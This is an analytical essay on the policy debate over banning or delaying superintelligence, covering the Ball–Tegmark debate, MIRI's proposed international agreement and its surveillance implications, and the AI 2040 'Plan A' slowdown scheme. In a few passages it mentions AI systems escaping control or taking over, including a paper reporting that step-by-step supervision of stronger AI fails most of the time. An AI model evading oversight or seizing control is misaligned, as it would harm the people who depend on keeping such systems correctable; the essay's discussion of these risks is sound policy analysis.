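Ball's first objection to the product-law scheme was that a company cannot prove a negative. Aviation regulators set rules for a plane's parts, such as the metal in a turbine blade and how the blade's maker manages risk, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Ball could not see what the equivalent rules would be for a system that can do almost anything.

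But Ball also said that if researchers turned their fears into tests with a clear pass mark, he would support using them, and he expected the AI labs to run them without a law. So he may object only to approval without a good test, and he has changed his mind on evidence before. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks, but supported its narrower successor, SB 53, after OpenAI's o1 model convinced him that AI would soon have dangerous skills in biology and hacking. He could trace a path from such a model to a virus in a laboratory, but he had not seen anyone trace one to human extinction. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide could not have traced the path to birth defects either.

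Ball's second objection was that an agency that approved general systems could claim a say in almost any part of the economy, because people use AI for everything. He doubted that elected politicians would limit the agency to extinction risks. He thought they would want it to prevent job losses too, and that industries threatened by AI would use it as a "cudgel" against useful technology.

Ball illustrated this with a thought experiment in which the nine justices of the Supreme Court had to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but it would not worry him much, because he expected all nine to clear a hypothetical GPT-7. If union representatives and other interested groups voted instead on whether the model was good for the economy, he thought they might block it.

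Tegmark accepted that the process could become very political. He had asked the first signatories why they signed, and their answers support Ball's case. The retired admiral Mike Mullen worried about national security, Steve Bannon about workers who would depend on handouts, and religious leaders about human dignity. If these people helped design an agency, they would probably want it to consider more than takeover. Tegmark suggested starting with one light requirement, a numerical case that a system would not overthrow the US government, and arguing about other requirements later. Ball predicted that the others would soon follow.

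In a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, he cited as evidence laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services. He saw the laws as a way for therapists to protect their trade. He feared that interest groups would take over a safety regulator in the same way and distract it from the catastrophic risks it was meant to prevent.

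In that interview he also said that early regulation is dangerous even when the motive is good, because governments rarely correct their rules and one based on a mistaken guess about the technology can last for decades. His example was AI that keeps learning after its release. If developers achieve this by giving a model a much longer working memory, regulators will not have to change much. If the model can rewrite itself as it learns, the risks are very different, and a rule designed for one kind of system would suit the other badly. He made an exception for quantum computers, because mathematicians already know which codes they could break and governments can prepare replacements.

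In the debate he gave the FDA as an example of this kind of mistake. It judges drugs by their average result in large groups, but he said researchers now know cancers differ so much between patients that many people need individual treatments. Too many organisations now depend on the old system for anyone to change it easily. He still thought companies should test drugs before giving them to people.

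Wiblin replied that governments that wait for a clear picture may act too late, and that early rules would give them time to find and fix their errors. Ball said he would bet his own money on forecasts about AI, but that being 60 or 70 percent sure was not enough to impose a policy on everyone else. This is a good principle when people can recover from a mistake, but it works less well when they cannot, because the decision to wait is then also permanent. Ball told Tegmark that safety standards for general AI models would develop over the next decade or longer, and accepted that superintelligence might arrive first.

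### Tyranny through licensing

When the host asked for his nightmare scenario, Ball described a society like that of the Middle Ages, where a small group controls the technology, also a tool of violence, and rules without real democratic legitimacy. Below it are people who live off legal privileges, and below them a large class with almost no power over their own lives. He thought this outcome was very likely, and that many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make it "substantially likelier". He thought defeat by China would be bad, but not the worst outcome.

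He did not explain how a licence would lead to this, but most of the steps appear in his interview with 80,000 Hours. AI would do most of the thinking that people are now paid to do, a few companies would own it, and some people would keep an income because the law protects their jobs, such as lawyers if courts insist on a human one. Ball thought that open models, which anyone can download and run, might prevent this by spreading the technology widely, and he had entered the field partly to defend them. Regulation could make such models hard to publish, since a developer cannot recall one after release. Powerful AI would then belong to the firms that could get approval and to the government that gave it.

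Most of this could happen without any licensing. Ball himself said that a $50 trillion OpenAI would be a very big problem, and admitted that he might be wrong about open models. Tegmark said that opponents of superintelligence feared it would give enormous power to a few people in San Francisco. Both sides fear that a small group will own the technology, but they disagree about which policy would make this more likely, and neither offered much evidence. The FDA has not turned drug companies into rulers, but no drug can replace workers and soldiers. If AI could, Ball would have more reason to fear the licence holders, but the case for Tegmark's licensing would also be stronger.

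Ball told Wiblin he would prefer something like bank supervision. The government would charter and audit several private organisations, which would examine the leading laboratories and raise concerns privately, even when a laboratory had not broken a rule. This would spread power more widely than a single agency would. But American banks need a charter before they can open, so the system he admires requires a licence from the start. And if his supervisors could not stop a laboratory from launching a model, they could not prevent the disaster Tegmark fears.

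### China's own interest

Ball doubted that governments would cooperate on a global ban. Tegmark replied that China would stop uncontrollable AI out of self-interest. He distinguished the race for economic, technological and military dominance, in which countries build tools they can control, from a "suicide race" to release a superintelligence they cannot control. He thought the Chinese Communist Party cared too much about control to let a company build something that could overthrow it.

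As evidence, Tegmark repeated a story from Elon Musk, who said he had met senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 and warned them that a superintelligence built in China would run the country in place of the Party. Tegmark said the officials looked dismayed, and that China introduced its first AI regulations within a month or so. The dates do not support him, because China had regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes in January 2023, and it published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, before Musk visited Beijing at the end of May. Those rules mostly concern the content that chatbots produce and who is responsible for it. They show that the Party wants to control AI companies, but not that it fears losing control to a machine. A better sign of concern in China is that the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed the Statement, as The Cognitive Revolution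 mentions.

Even if Tegmark is right about the Party's motives, its leaders would forbid only a system they believed they could not control. Engineers might assure them that they could control it, and leaders who thought the United States was ahead would be tempted to believe them. Ball told Wiblin that China's government did not seem very interested in general AI yet, and he worried about what it would do if it became interested late and felt behind.

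A rule that stops companies does not stop the government. Tegmark was confident that Chinese officials watch DeepSeek and other companies more closely than Washington watches American ones. But nobody outside the Chinese government supervises its secret laboratories. An autocrat might also want a powerful AI if he expected it to obey him. When Wiblin raised the possibility of leaders handing control of their armed forces to AI, Ball thought no democratic leader would have a reason to do so, but found autocracies harder to predict.

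Tegmark's argument therefore works better against the objection that Chinese companies would cheat than against the objection that a ban needs authoritarian power. He was sure that China could enforce a ban partly because its government already has that power. A democracy would have to find secret projects another way.

Tegmark did not discuss other countries. American product law can reach a foreign company that wants American customers, as it reaches foreign drug makers, but not a laboratory in a third country that sells nothing in the United States. A superintelligence that escaped from such a laboratory would be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would deal with such a country through trade controls, threats and, as a last resort, airstrikes. Tegmark's proposal involves no coercion of states because he left out the cases where coercion might be necessary. He could answer that the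 United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power and could persuade other countries, but that answer would be weaker if dangerous systems came to need fewer chips.

Ball hardly pressed Tegmark on this. He only mentioned the disadvantage of slowing down while other countries did not, because it was not his main objection. In September he had agreed with Wiblin that the United States and China would both benefit from assuring each other that they would not build superintelligence prematurely, and he thought President Trump might be unusually willing to make a deal. Ball and Tegmark were closer on China than the debate suggests.

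### The gap between 0.01 and 90 percent

The host asked both men how likely AI was to take over and cause an extinction-scale catastrophe if governments added no more regulation. Tegmark said more than 90 percent, and Ball said less than 1 percent, "0.01% or something like that". According to The Cognitive Revolution, Ball later wrote that he had made up his number on the spot because he considers the concept unserious.

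Tegmark relied on a paper he had written with three students about the most popular proposal for controlling a superintelligence, in which people use trusted systems to supervise slightly stronger ones, step by step. He said that control failed 92 percent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. But another method might still work if this one fails, so the paper alone cannot establish the wider estimate.

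Ball defended his low estimate by arguing that people adapt to new technology, which those who try to imagine its dangers tend to forget. He added that iron and computers had helped people make better iron and computers without any runaway process. He also thought a laboratory whose model seemed likely to overthrow the government would keep it back and call the authorities. Tegmark replied that humans had always been part of those earlier cycles of improvement and might not be part of this one. He also said that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it if they had known what it did. The thalidomide point is the strongest, since Ball's confidence in the laboratories depends on their noticing the danger in time.

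A simple calculation shows how much the estimates affect the amount of coercion each man could accept. Suppose again that lasting tyranny is half as bad as extinction, and that a strict regulator would remove all the risk of catastrophe but create some risk of tyranny. The regulator is worth having if

0.5 × chance of tyranny < chance of catastrophe.

The table applies this to four estimates. Wiblin puts the danger at around 10 percent. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* reports a mean of about 14 percent among surveyed AI researchers, but treats the enormous spread in their answers as a reason to distrust all of them.

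| Whose estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Highest chance of tyranny worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.01% | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| Wiblin | about 10% | about 20% |
| Surveyed researchers (mean) | about 14% | about 28% |
| Tegmark | over 90% | any |

Nobody could be confident that a powerful agency had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming tyrannical, so if Ball's figure is right, almost no such agency is worth the risk. If Tegmark's is right, even certain tyranny would be better than doing nothing, although he does not expect his agency to become tyrannical.

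Ball's estimate of 0.01 percent still justifies some precautions. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that chance would amount to 800,000 expected deaths, about twice as many as die on American roads in ten years. Ball supports some precautions, including disclosure requirements for AI companies, whistleblower protections and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

He also told Wiblin that anyone who shared Yudkowsky's assumptions, and his confidence in them, should want a global pause. He thought that guarding against rogue AI would mean monitoring all the world's computing power, licensing large purchases of it as if it were uranium, and setting up something like the international nuclear inspectorate. He expected far more government surveillance of business and private life. So Ball believes a serious ban would need the powers its critics fear, but he opposes one mainly because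 he doubts the danger.

Wiblin did not accept that the sacrifice had to be so great. If the risk was about 10 percent, he said, companies could study how their models work, disclose more about them, choose training data more carefully and use other AI systems to watch for misbehaviour. Ball thought all of this would help, but that governments would still need an international body if one malicious builder could destroy the world.

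After the debate, Shapira concluded that if both men moved their risk estimates to something like 25 percent, they would start proposing similar policies. That is probably too hopeful, because Ball also thinks an approval agency could make AI less safe. A higher estimate would give him more reason to want protection but would not persuade him that such an agency could provide it.

### The 95 percent, and Ball's closing remark

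Tegmark repeated in his opening statement that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In his closing statement, he said the same 95 percent "clearly agree" that humans should stay in charge and not build something that takes over from them. FLI's poll does not support the closing claim, because the 95 percent are everyone who did not want superhuman AI as quickly as possible, including people who would leave its development to companies. The 64 percent who opposed development, at least until someone proves it safe, are better evidence for the Statement.

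Without disputing the number, Ball replied that the founders of the United States distrusted raw public opinion and made laws hard to pass because governments back laws with force. On that view, even a large polling majority would not be enough to justify giving officials a new power.

Near the end, Ball remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. This was largely true, but Ball had drifted from it too. He gave his October argument about a global monopoly only a few sentences in his opening, and he spent most of the remaining time on licensing because Tegmark had proposed it.

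Tegmark defended the Statement's purpose and its vagueness, and a safety standard that no superintelligence could yet meet would work much like a temporary ban. But he said the law should ban harmful outcomes instead of defining and banning superintelligence, and he barely discussed the requirement for public support. Under his scheme, a panel of independent experts could approve a superintelligence that most Americans opposed, which the Statement would not allow.

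## November 2025 to mid-2026: MIRI's fuller agreement and its answer to the charge

Dean Ball had predicted that any real version of the Statement's policy would not feel nice to sign. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published one in November 2025, the month Ball debated Tegmark. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues quote the Statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition and describe how it could work in practice. They do not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon, and offer it as a goal to work towards.

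The agreement would go beyond the ban on superintelligence that the Statement's signatories want. The MIRI team wants to stop AI from becoming more capable in general, and to do so before anyone builds a system that can do AI research by itself. They fear such a system could improve AI faster than governments could react. The agreement keeps the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs.

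It also leaves out one of the Statement's conditions, public support. The team's provisional conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls against misuse. They also include the creation of "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution", which is close to the institution that Ball said a ban would lead to. A project that everyone monitors need not be a monopoly, and the team says the details are open to debate. Still, the list makes Ball's forecast look more plausible than it did in October.

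The halt could last for decades. The team argues that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long wait and can end the halt early if the problem turns out to be easy. A five-year pause might reduce the danger a good deal, but it might not be enough. They also think governments will need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. This is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe, but it means any powers the agreement creates would outlast many governments.

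### Two governments in charge

The draft treaty on the book's website gave every member state a vote and set up a 15-member council with no vetoes. In the MIRI agreement, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. They appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, the organisation that would run the system day to day, and either can veto its decisions. They may invite other countries to join a debate, but not to vote. The MIRI team says this reflects who leads in AI, and that an agreement with fewer decision-makers is easier to adapt.

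The United States and China would find this version much easier to ratify, because either could block an inspection of its own territory or a council finding that it had committed a violation. The council would also review any military strike on a data centre afterwards, but it presumably could not condemn a strike by the United States or China without the attacker's vote.

Other countries would have less protection under the agreement than under the draft treaty. The draft treaty let a developer who reported a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP start it if the agency did not answer within 30 days. The agreement requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be physically present at the site. A group of Brazilian hospitals that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need both signatures, unless the technical body had already made an exception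 for medical work. The draft treaty also let any single member block an amendment. Under the agreement, the two council members can amend the terms for everyone, and other members can only send them recommendations.

The team writes that the council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the nuclear non-proliferation system. That board, part of the International Atomic Energy Agency, has 35 members, and the agency's member states elect most of them. The team also cites a closer precedent, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. But those treaties limited only the two countries' own weapons, whereas this agreement would let two countries set rules for the rest of the world.

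The team wants a worldwide halt because they expect developers elsewhere to catch up otherwise. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that somebody else would take perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere. They expect most states to join willingly once their leaders understand the danger, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure. They think a determined coalition could "sufficiently suppress other AI development" in states that don't join. Critics had objected to this coercion of states since 2023, but now two governments would direct it.

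Neither the United States nor China would let the other turn the technical body into its own instrument. Giving power to these two rivals is therefore probably a better safeguard against capture by one government than a majority vote among 15 members, where a great power could lean on smaller ones. It does much less for people whom neither government wants to defend, such as a researcher in a third country or a dissident in China. In those cases the two governments could easily agree, or not interfere with each other.

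The team expects the council might grow as other states with power over AI development ask for seats, but MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China.

### The road to the agreement

The team also describes how governments could reach the agreement in stages, although they call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

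1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Each begins to track chips and AI research at home.
2. They exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
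5. The world works on alignment and on the social problems that superintelligence would bring.
6. Governments allow superintelligence once people know how to build it safely.

A gradual approach is less risky for liberty in one respect, because governments can stop if an early step goes badly. But tracking of AI research begins in the first stage, and the articles that protect confidential information and whistleblowers come only in the fourth. If negotiations failed in between, both governments would have a new system for watching researchers and no treaty to limit it.

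### Centralised chips

The team concedes that governments could abuse the agreement, particularly its centralised infrastructure, its monitoring of training runs and its tracking of researchers.

As in the draft treaty, owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The team notes that the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. The council could still limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The technical body could also require devices that let the council switch off chips remotely if the council could not verify how their owners were using them.

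The rules would be less strict for governments than for private owners. Because intelligence agencies and armed forces might not want foreigners in their data centres, the agreement allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. The team added this to make the agreement more acceptable, and warns that some countries may find it unfair. Anyone worried about authoritarianism would want stricter checks on governments, but under this provision a secret police force could end up with more privacy than a university.

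The agreement also defines a cluster more strictly. The draft treaty counted only computing capacity, but the agreement also covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The team wants to prevent people from training a model across many small, unmonitored sites. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, for about $10,000. Three of them together would have 1,536 gigabytes. They would count as a cluster if officials classed them as AI chips, a question the agreement leaves to an annex. MIRI compares the limit to a computer cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, which fairly describes 16 H100s but not three desktop computers.

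The team considered the simpler alternative of destroying the chips and the factories that make them. They think a country would then need a decade or more to rebuild enough hardware to build a superintelligence. Nobody would have a central stock of chips to seize, and inspectors would have far less to inspect. The team preferred to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI. Many people would agree with that choice, but it means the centralised infrastructure is partly there to preserve useful AI, and a ban doesn't strictly require it.

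### Finding the chips

Intelligence agencies and police would look for the chips together, starting with the biggest sites and working down to the legal limit over two years. The agreement gives each member only 120 days to locate all its clusters, so most countries would probably be in breach long before the team expects the search to end.

The team lists 11 methods and rates how useful each would be at different sizes. The table shows the ones they rate as very useful to a country searching its own territory.

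| Chips in the cluster (H100-equivalents) | When the search should be complete | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
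| 16 | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | Never | None |

Near the legal limit, the police would need methods like those they use against drug dealers, such as pretending to buy or sell chips. The team has some reason to suggest this, since they think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. National leaders could also encourage the public to report hidden chips as a "patriotic or humanitarian duty". A democracy might do that without much harm, but it could do more harm in a dictatorship, where people already denounce their neighbours for worse reasons.

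### Why the agreement bans research

The MIRI team writes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but accepts it because a limit on chips would not last if researchers kept improving their methods.

They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After a year of progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable AI in eight months, and after two years in less than three months. To keep the original delay, governments would have to cut the permitted number of chips threefold each year as well. After *t* years the limit would be 16 ÷ 3^*t* chips. It would fall to a single chip when 3^*t* = 16, so

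*t* = log 16 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

MIRI says that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. On that basis, the limit would reach a powerful home computer after about 3.5 years and a more ordinary one after about 4.6.

Progress could also come in jumps. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another such invention would bring the limit down from 16 chips to about two, perhaps without warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far less computing than current methods, which would make a limit on chips almost useless.

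In its table of search methods, the team says it thinks no method would help for a single chip and that governments would never finish the search. The team doubts that anyone could monitor home computers and says it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. It therefore proposes restricting the work of a small number of researchers instead.

This is a serious reply to the surveillance charge. Anyone who accepts that governments must stop superintelligence for decades has to choose between restricting research and inspecting homes, and restricting research is plainly better. But someone who rejects the halt doesn't have to choose either. Ball, for example, could agree with every step of the calculation and take it as a reason not to begin the halt.

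The team did not write their moral objection into the agreement. The technical body can lower the size above which it monitors clusters, subject to a veto, and like the draft treaty, the agreement sets no minimum. If the research ban failed, the two council members would have the legal power to extend monitoring to home computers. One sentence setting a minimum that the council may never go below could fix this. But governments might then one day have to let the ban lapse instead of enforcing it, and the team may not want to promise that.

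Even a successful research ban might not keep the limit from falling for as long as the team wants. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making such research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of the previous level, and calls this figure speculative. If 10 percent continued and progress slowed in proportion, the limit would reach one chip after about 25 years and a powerful home computer after about 35. That is roughly how long the halt itself might last. In practice, a tenth of the effort would probably produce more than a tenth of the progress, because researchers would try the most promising ideas first. The ban would therefore delay the choice about home computers, and the team has to hope that somebody solves alignment before that choice has to be made.

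### Who would be watched

The agreement describes the forbidden research more narrowly than the draft treaty did. It restricts new training methods that would "significantly" raise general capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed, and it encourages work on particular uses, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. But in notes to the same article, MIRI's team writes that the ban would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". The technical body would decide which reading applies and could later revise its decision. The team thinks penalties may need to be severe, and cites the prison sentences in the 1946 American law on atomic secrets.

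They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. They added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models, which came to 2,708, and roughly doubled that to allow for companies that publish no names. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. That figure is probably the better guide to how many people could be monitored, because the agreement would allow monitoring of anyone who has worked on a restricted topic or now works in an "adjacent" area.

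The MIRI team made one concession to these people. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* let an international agency monitor their employment and whereabouts, but the agreement mentions only employment. Another change went the other way. In the draft treaty, the agency would interview researchers. Under the agreement, the United States and China would do it themselves, and they would also place their own auditors inside some organisations.

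The researcher's home state may supervise an interview to prevent misconduct, which would help an American whom Chinese officials wanted to question. But the agreement does not define "home state". If the term means the country of citizenship, supervision would not help a Uyghur computer scientist who lives in Germany but is still a Chinese citizen. The agreement also does not let researchers refuse an interview on the grounds that they have reason to fear the interviewers.

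### What the June 2026 paper adds

Scher explains why governments could not rely on finding chips. An earlier MIRI study found that researchers had developed around half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. That is half the legal limit, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all the clusters of that size. Researchers need more chips to check that an idea still works at a large scale, which makes the later stages easier to detect. But much of the forbidden work could happen on equipment that anyone may own, so governments would have to watch the people doing it.

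Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban or make it easier to keep. Governments could intercept the communications of people they considered high-risk, examine their finances and question "those close to them". Inspectors could search their property and computers. At declared organisations, employees might have to use computers with monitoring software and work in secure rooms without their own phones. They might have to submit research plans before starting and results before publishing.

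He ranks the ways to find secret projects by priority, with whistleblowers first, lie detectors second to last, and sting operations last. He admits that scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, but thinks that even a weak signal could justify further investigation. That is a poor standard for a free country, because a nervous researcher who fails the test could then face a search of their home.

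The list is a catalogue rather than a plan, and Scher says that some of the methods may turn out to be undesirable. He includes some protections that the agreement lacks. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Software could review an organisation's code and pass it to a human only if it found signs of forbidden work. Scher expects most companies and researchers to obey the law, so governments might need the harsher methods only for a few.

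One of the methods would affect far more people than just researchers. If existing AI models could do forbidden research, someone would have to check that nobody used them for it. Scher suggests that software could scan every request to the models and every response. AI companies already scan requests for some kinds of misuse, but under this method they would have to prove to outside inspectors that they had scanned everything, which he thinks would be very difficult.

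In November 2025, the MIRI team argued that governments should stop before anyone trained an AI that was dangerous to use, because controls on use "would require more invasive measures". By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. If he is right, governments have probably already missed the chance to adopt the milder version, without controls on use. Those controls strengthen the surveillance charge more than anything else in the paper, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and some tell them things they would not tell a friend.

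Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This is true of an AI working alone in a data centre, but scanning a person's conversation with an AI also monitors what the person says.

He is also more specific than the team had been about possible abuses. He writes that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use these methods for "political repression, suppression of legitimate research, surveillance overreach, and security leakage".

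### MIRI's answer to the charge

In its formal reply, the team argues that the present course is far more likely than the agreement to end in authoritarian rule, that governments already have many of the powers the agreement needs, and that safeguards could prevent misuse of the new ones.

They expect that, on the present course, a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight, possibly with government help. If the company managed to align it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in history. These people might have such an economic and military advantage that nobody could ever remove them. The agreement would prevent this and give the world time to build better institutions.

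The comparison is powerful when combined with the team's main fear. If the company failed to align its superintelligence, it would probably kill everyone, and if it succeeded, a handful of people might rule everyone else. In either case, a worldwide system of inspections looks like the lesser evil. Ball also fears that a small group will control AI, so the argument addresses one of his own concerns.

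The team gives no source for the figure of one to ten people. Company executives answer to courts, shareholders and governments, at least until their AI is strong enough to ignore them. A government might also take over the project before it finished, which would involve more people but not necessarily be safer. The argument depends on one developer getting far ahead and staying in control of its system. If several companies had similar systems, none of them would have that kind of power.

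A worse alternative can justify the drawbacks that any effective ban would have, such as inspections of data centres, but not faults that the team could fix by changing the text. A ban would work about as well if other countries had some say over amendments, if researchers could appeal, and if the chip limit had a minimum.

The comparison also holds only as long as the halt does. The team admits that world leaders might one day fear a secret project so much that they consider "nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves". By then, they would know where nearly all the large chip clusters were and who had the skills to use them. The United States and China could then be much better placed to seize control of superintelligence than any company is now. In that case, the agreement would have delayed the concentration of power and moved it from companies to governments.

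The team argues that governments already have similar powers. It points out that the United States conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and that it controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These examples show that a country can have such powers and remain a democracy, but they are less reassuring about how governments use them. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful. That correction came only after a leak and depended on independent courts.

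All four of the team's examples are American. The team does not discuss how China, the other member of the council, uses its surveillance powers at home, or what would happen if Chinese officials, whom the courts there would not overrule, called a dissident's work forbidden research.

### Safeguards in the text

The third argument is only a couple of sentences long. The team writes that there are "likely safeguards that could be implemented" and names multilateral control, narrow authority and transparency. The articles partly provide for each.

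| Safeguard | What the articles specify | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral control | The United States and China must agree on council decisions, and each can veto the technical body | A vote for any other member |
| Narrow authority | Members may use force only to prevent superintelligence, and emergency changes lapse after 30 days without council approval | A minimum chip limit and a fixed definition of forbidden research |
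| Transparency | A government that uses force must publicly explain why, and all members may attend a review conference every three years | Public reports on how many people inspectors monitor, and for what reasons |

So each safeguard exists in some form, but mostly to protect states from one another. Reports on researchers, for example, go to the council, which should keep sensitive information confidential. That protects a researcher's privacy, but makes it hard for anyone outside to notice if officials harass people.

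The agreement keeps the draft treaty's protections for whistleblowers, but these cover people who report breaches of the agreement or other activities that might cause human extinction. They would not clearly cover an inspector who revealed that colleagues were using the system against a political opponent, though such a person might be the best protection against the abuse the team worries about.

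MIRI's later texts have not filled these gaps. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in July 2026, repeats the reply to the charge unchanged and refers readers elsewhere for the articles. The May summary omits the reply. It explains the article on verifying the research ban without mentioning interviews or employment checks, although MIRI warns that the summary leaves out a lot for brevity. It also describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes between members. Neutrality would be difficult in disputes that involved the United States or China, as the most serious ones probably would.

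Scher's international judge, who could refuse a warrant to search a suspect's home, is the most useful safeguard for suspects in any of these texts, but the agreement does not provide for such a judge.

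## 2026: chip limits, slowdown plans and the charge after the AI laboratories' own warnings

The Statement on Superintelligence had left enforcement open. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its signatories, and his co-authors proposed a scheme in *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the non-profit research group behind the report. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted a race that ended either in an AI takeover or in a global dictatorship. *AI 2040* describes a future in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls this policy Plan A and presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

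Plan A is milder than the Statement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, whereas the Statement would forbid it until scientists and the public agreed. Other signatories have not adopted the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that he was not endorsing it, and Nate Soares doubted that it would work as written. Still, critics of the Statement could now read a signatory's detailed account of who would hold which powers.

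### What Plan A would control

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had defended the Statement against Dean Ball, wrote some of the scenario's text. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he describes a deal that the United States and China could keep without trusting each other:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. The few companies that design and make the chips may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors.
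2. They find the existing chips, mostly through sales records and the enormous amounts of electricity that large data centres use.
3. They move the chips to secure data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is training.

Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This matters for the surveillance charge because Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips. It expects the deal to end before anyone could do much with them. MIRI's proposal would search for clusters as small as 16 chips, which police would need sting operations to find.

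Inside the monitored data centres, companies would keep training and selling better models. The two governments would raise a shared ceiling on what AI can do until the mid-2030s. They would pause once AI matched the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead halt dangerous advances now and keep only today's useful applications.

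Plan A also calls for companies to publish their research, though not the finished models, and for regulators to forbid only the most dangerous lines of work. MIRI would ban much of that research. Alexander describes nothing like MIRI's interviews with researchers and checks on their employment, so Plan A is far less intrusive on this point.

But published methods would also reach secret projects, and the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI keeps falling. Alexander writes that once academic hardware is enough, no deal of this kind can work, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. He concedes that stopping this trend entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. The authors would rather finish the work within a decade or two. If scientists had not solved alignment by then, governments would face the same choice MIRI tried to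 avoid by restricting research.

### Who would decide

Ball had predicted that a ban would produce a global monopoly. Plan A was meant to produce the opposite. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the plan has no single global regulator, and that each country would regulate its own companies while the others could verify what it was doing. Plan A projects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader.

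The United States and China would still set the pace. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He adds that including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes how the two governments would watch and threaten each other, but not how they would settle a disagreement. It quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job. American regulators think the method is too dangerous, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until Xi Jinping agrees to ban it if the United States does too. In general, the governments would ban whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout",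 thought unsafe.

The reviewer calls this a channel for well-informed brute force. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even this arrangement improved on the present one. That may be so, but the arrangement leaves weak countries worse off than a treaty with written voting rules would. MIRI's two-member council would give them no vote either, though they would at least know who had made a decision and under which article.

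China would also put data centres in Canada, and the United States would put some in Mongolia, so that each side could easily destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman complains that the plan treats the two host countries as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". He also thinks such exposed sites would tempt each side to strike first, because a government that waited might lose its chips.

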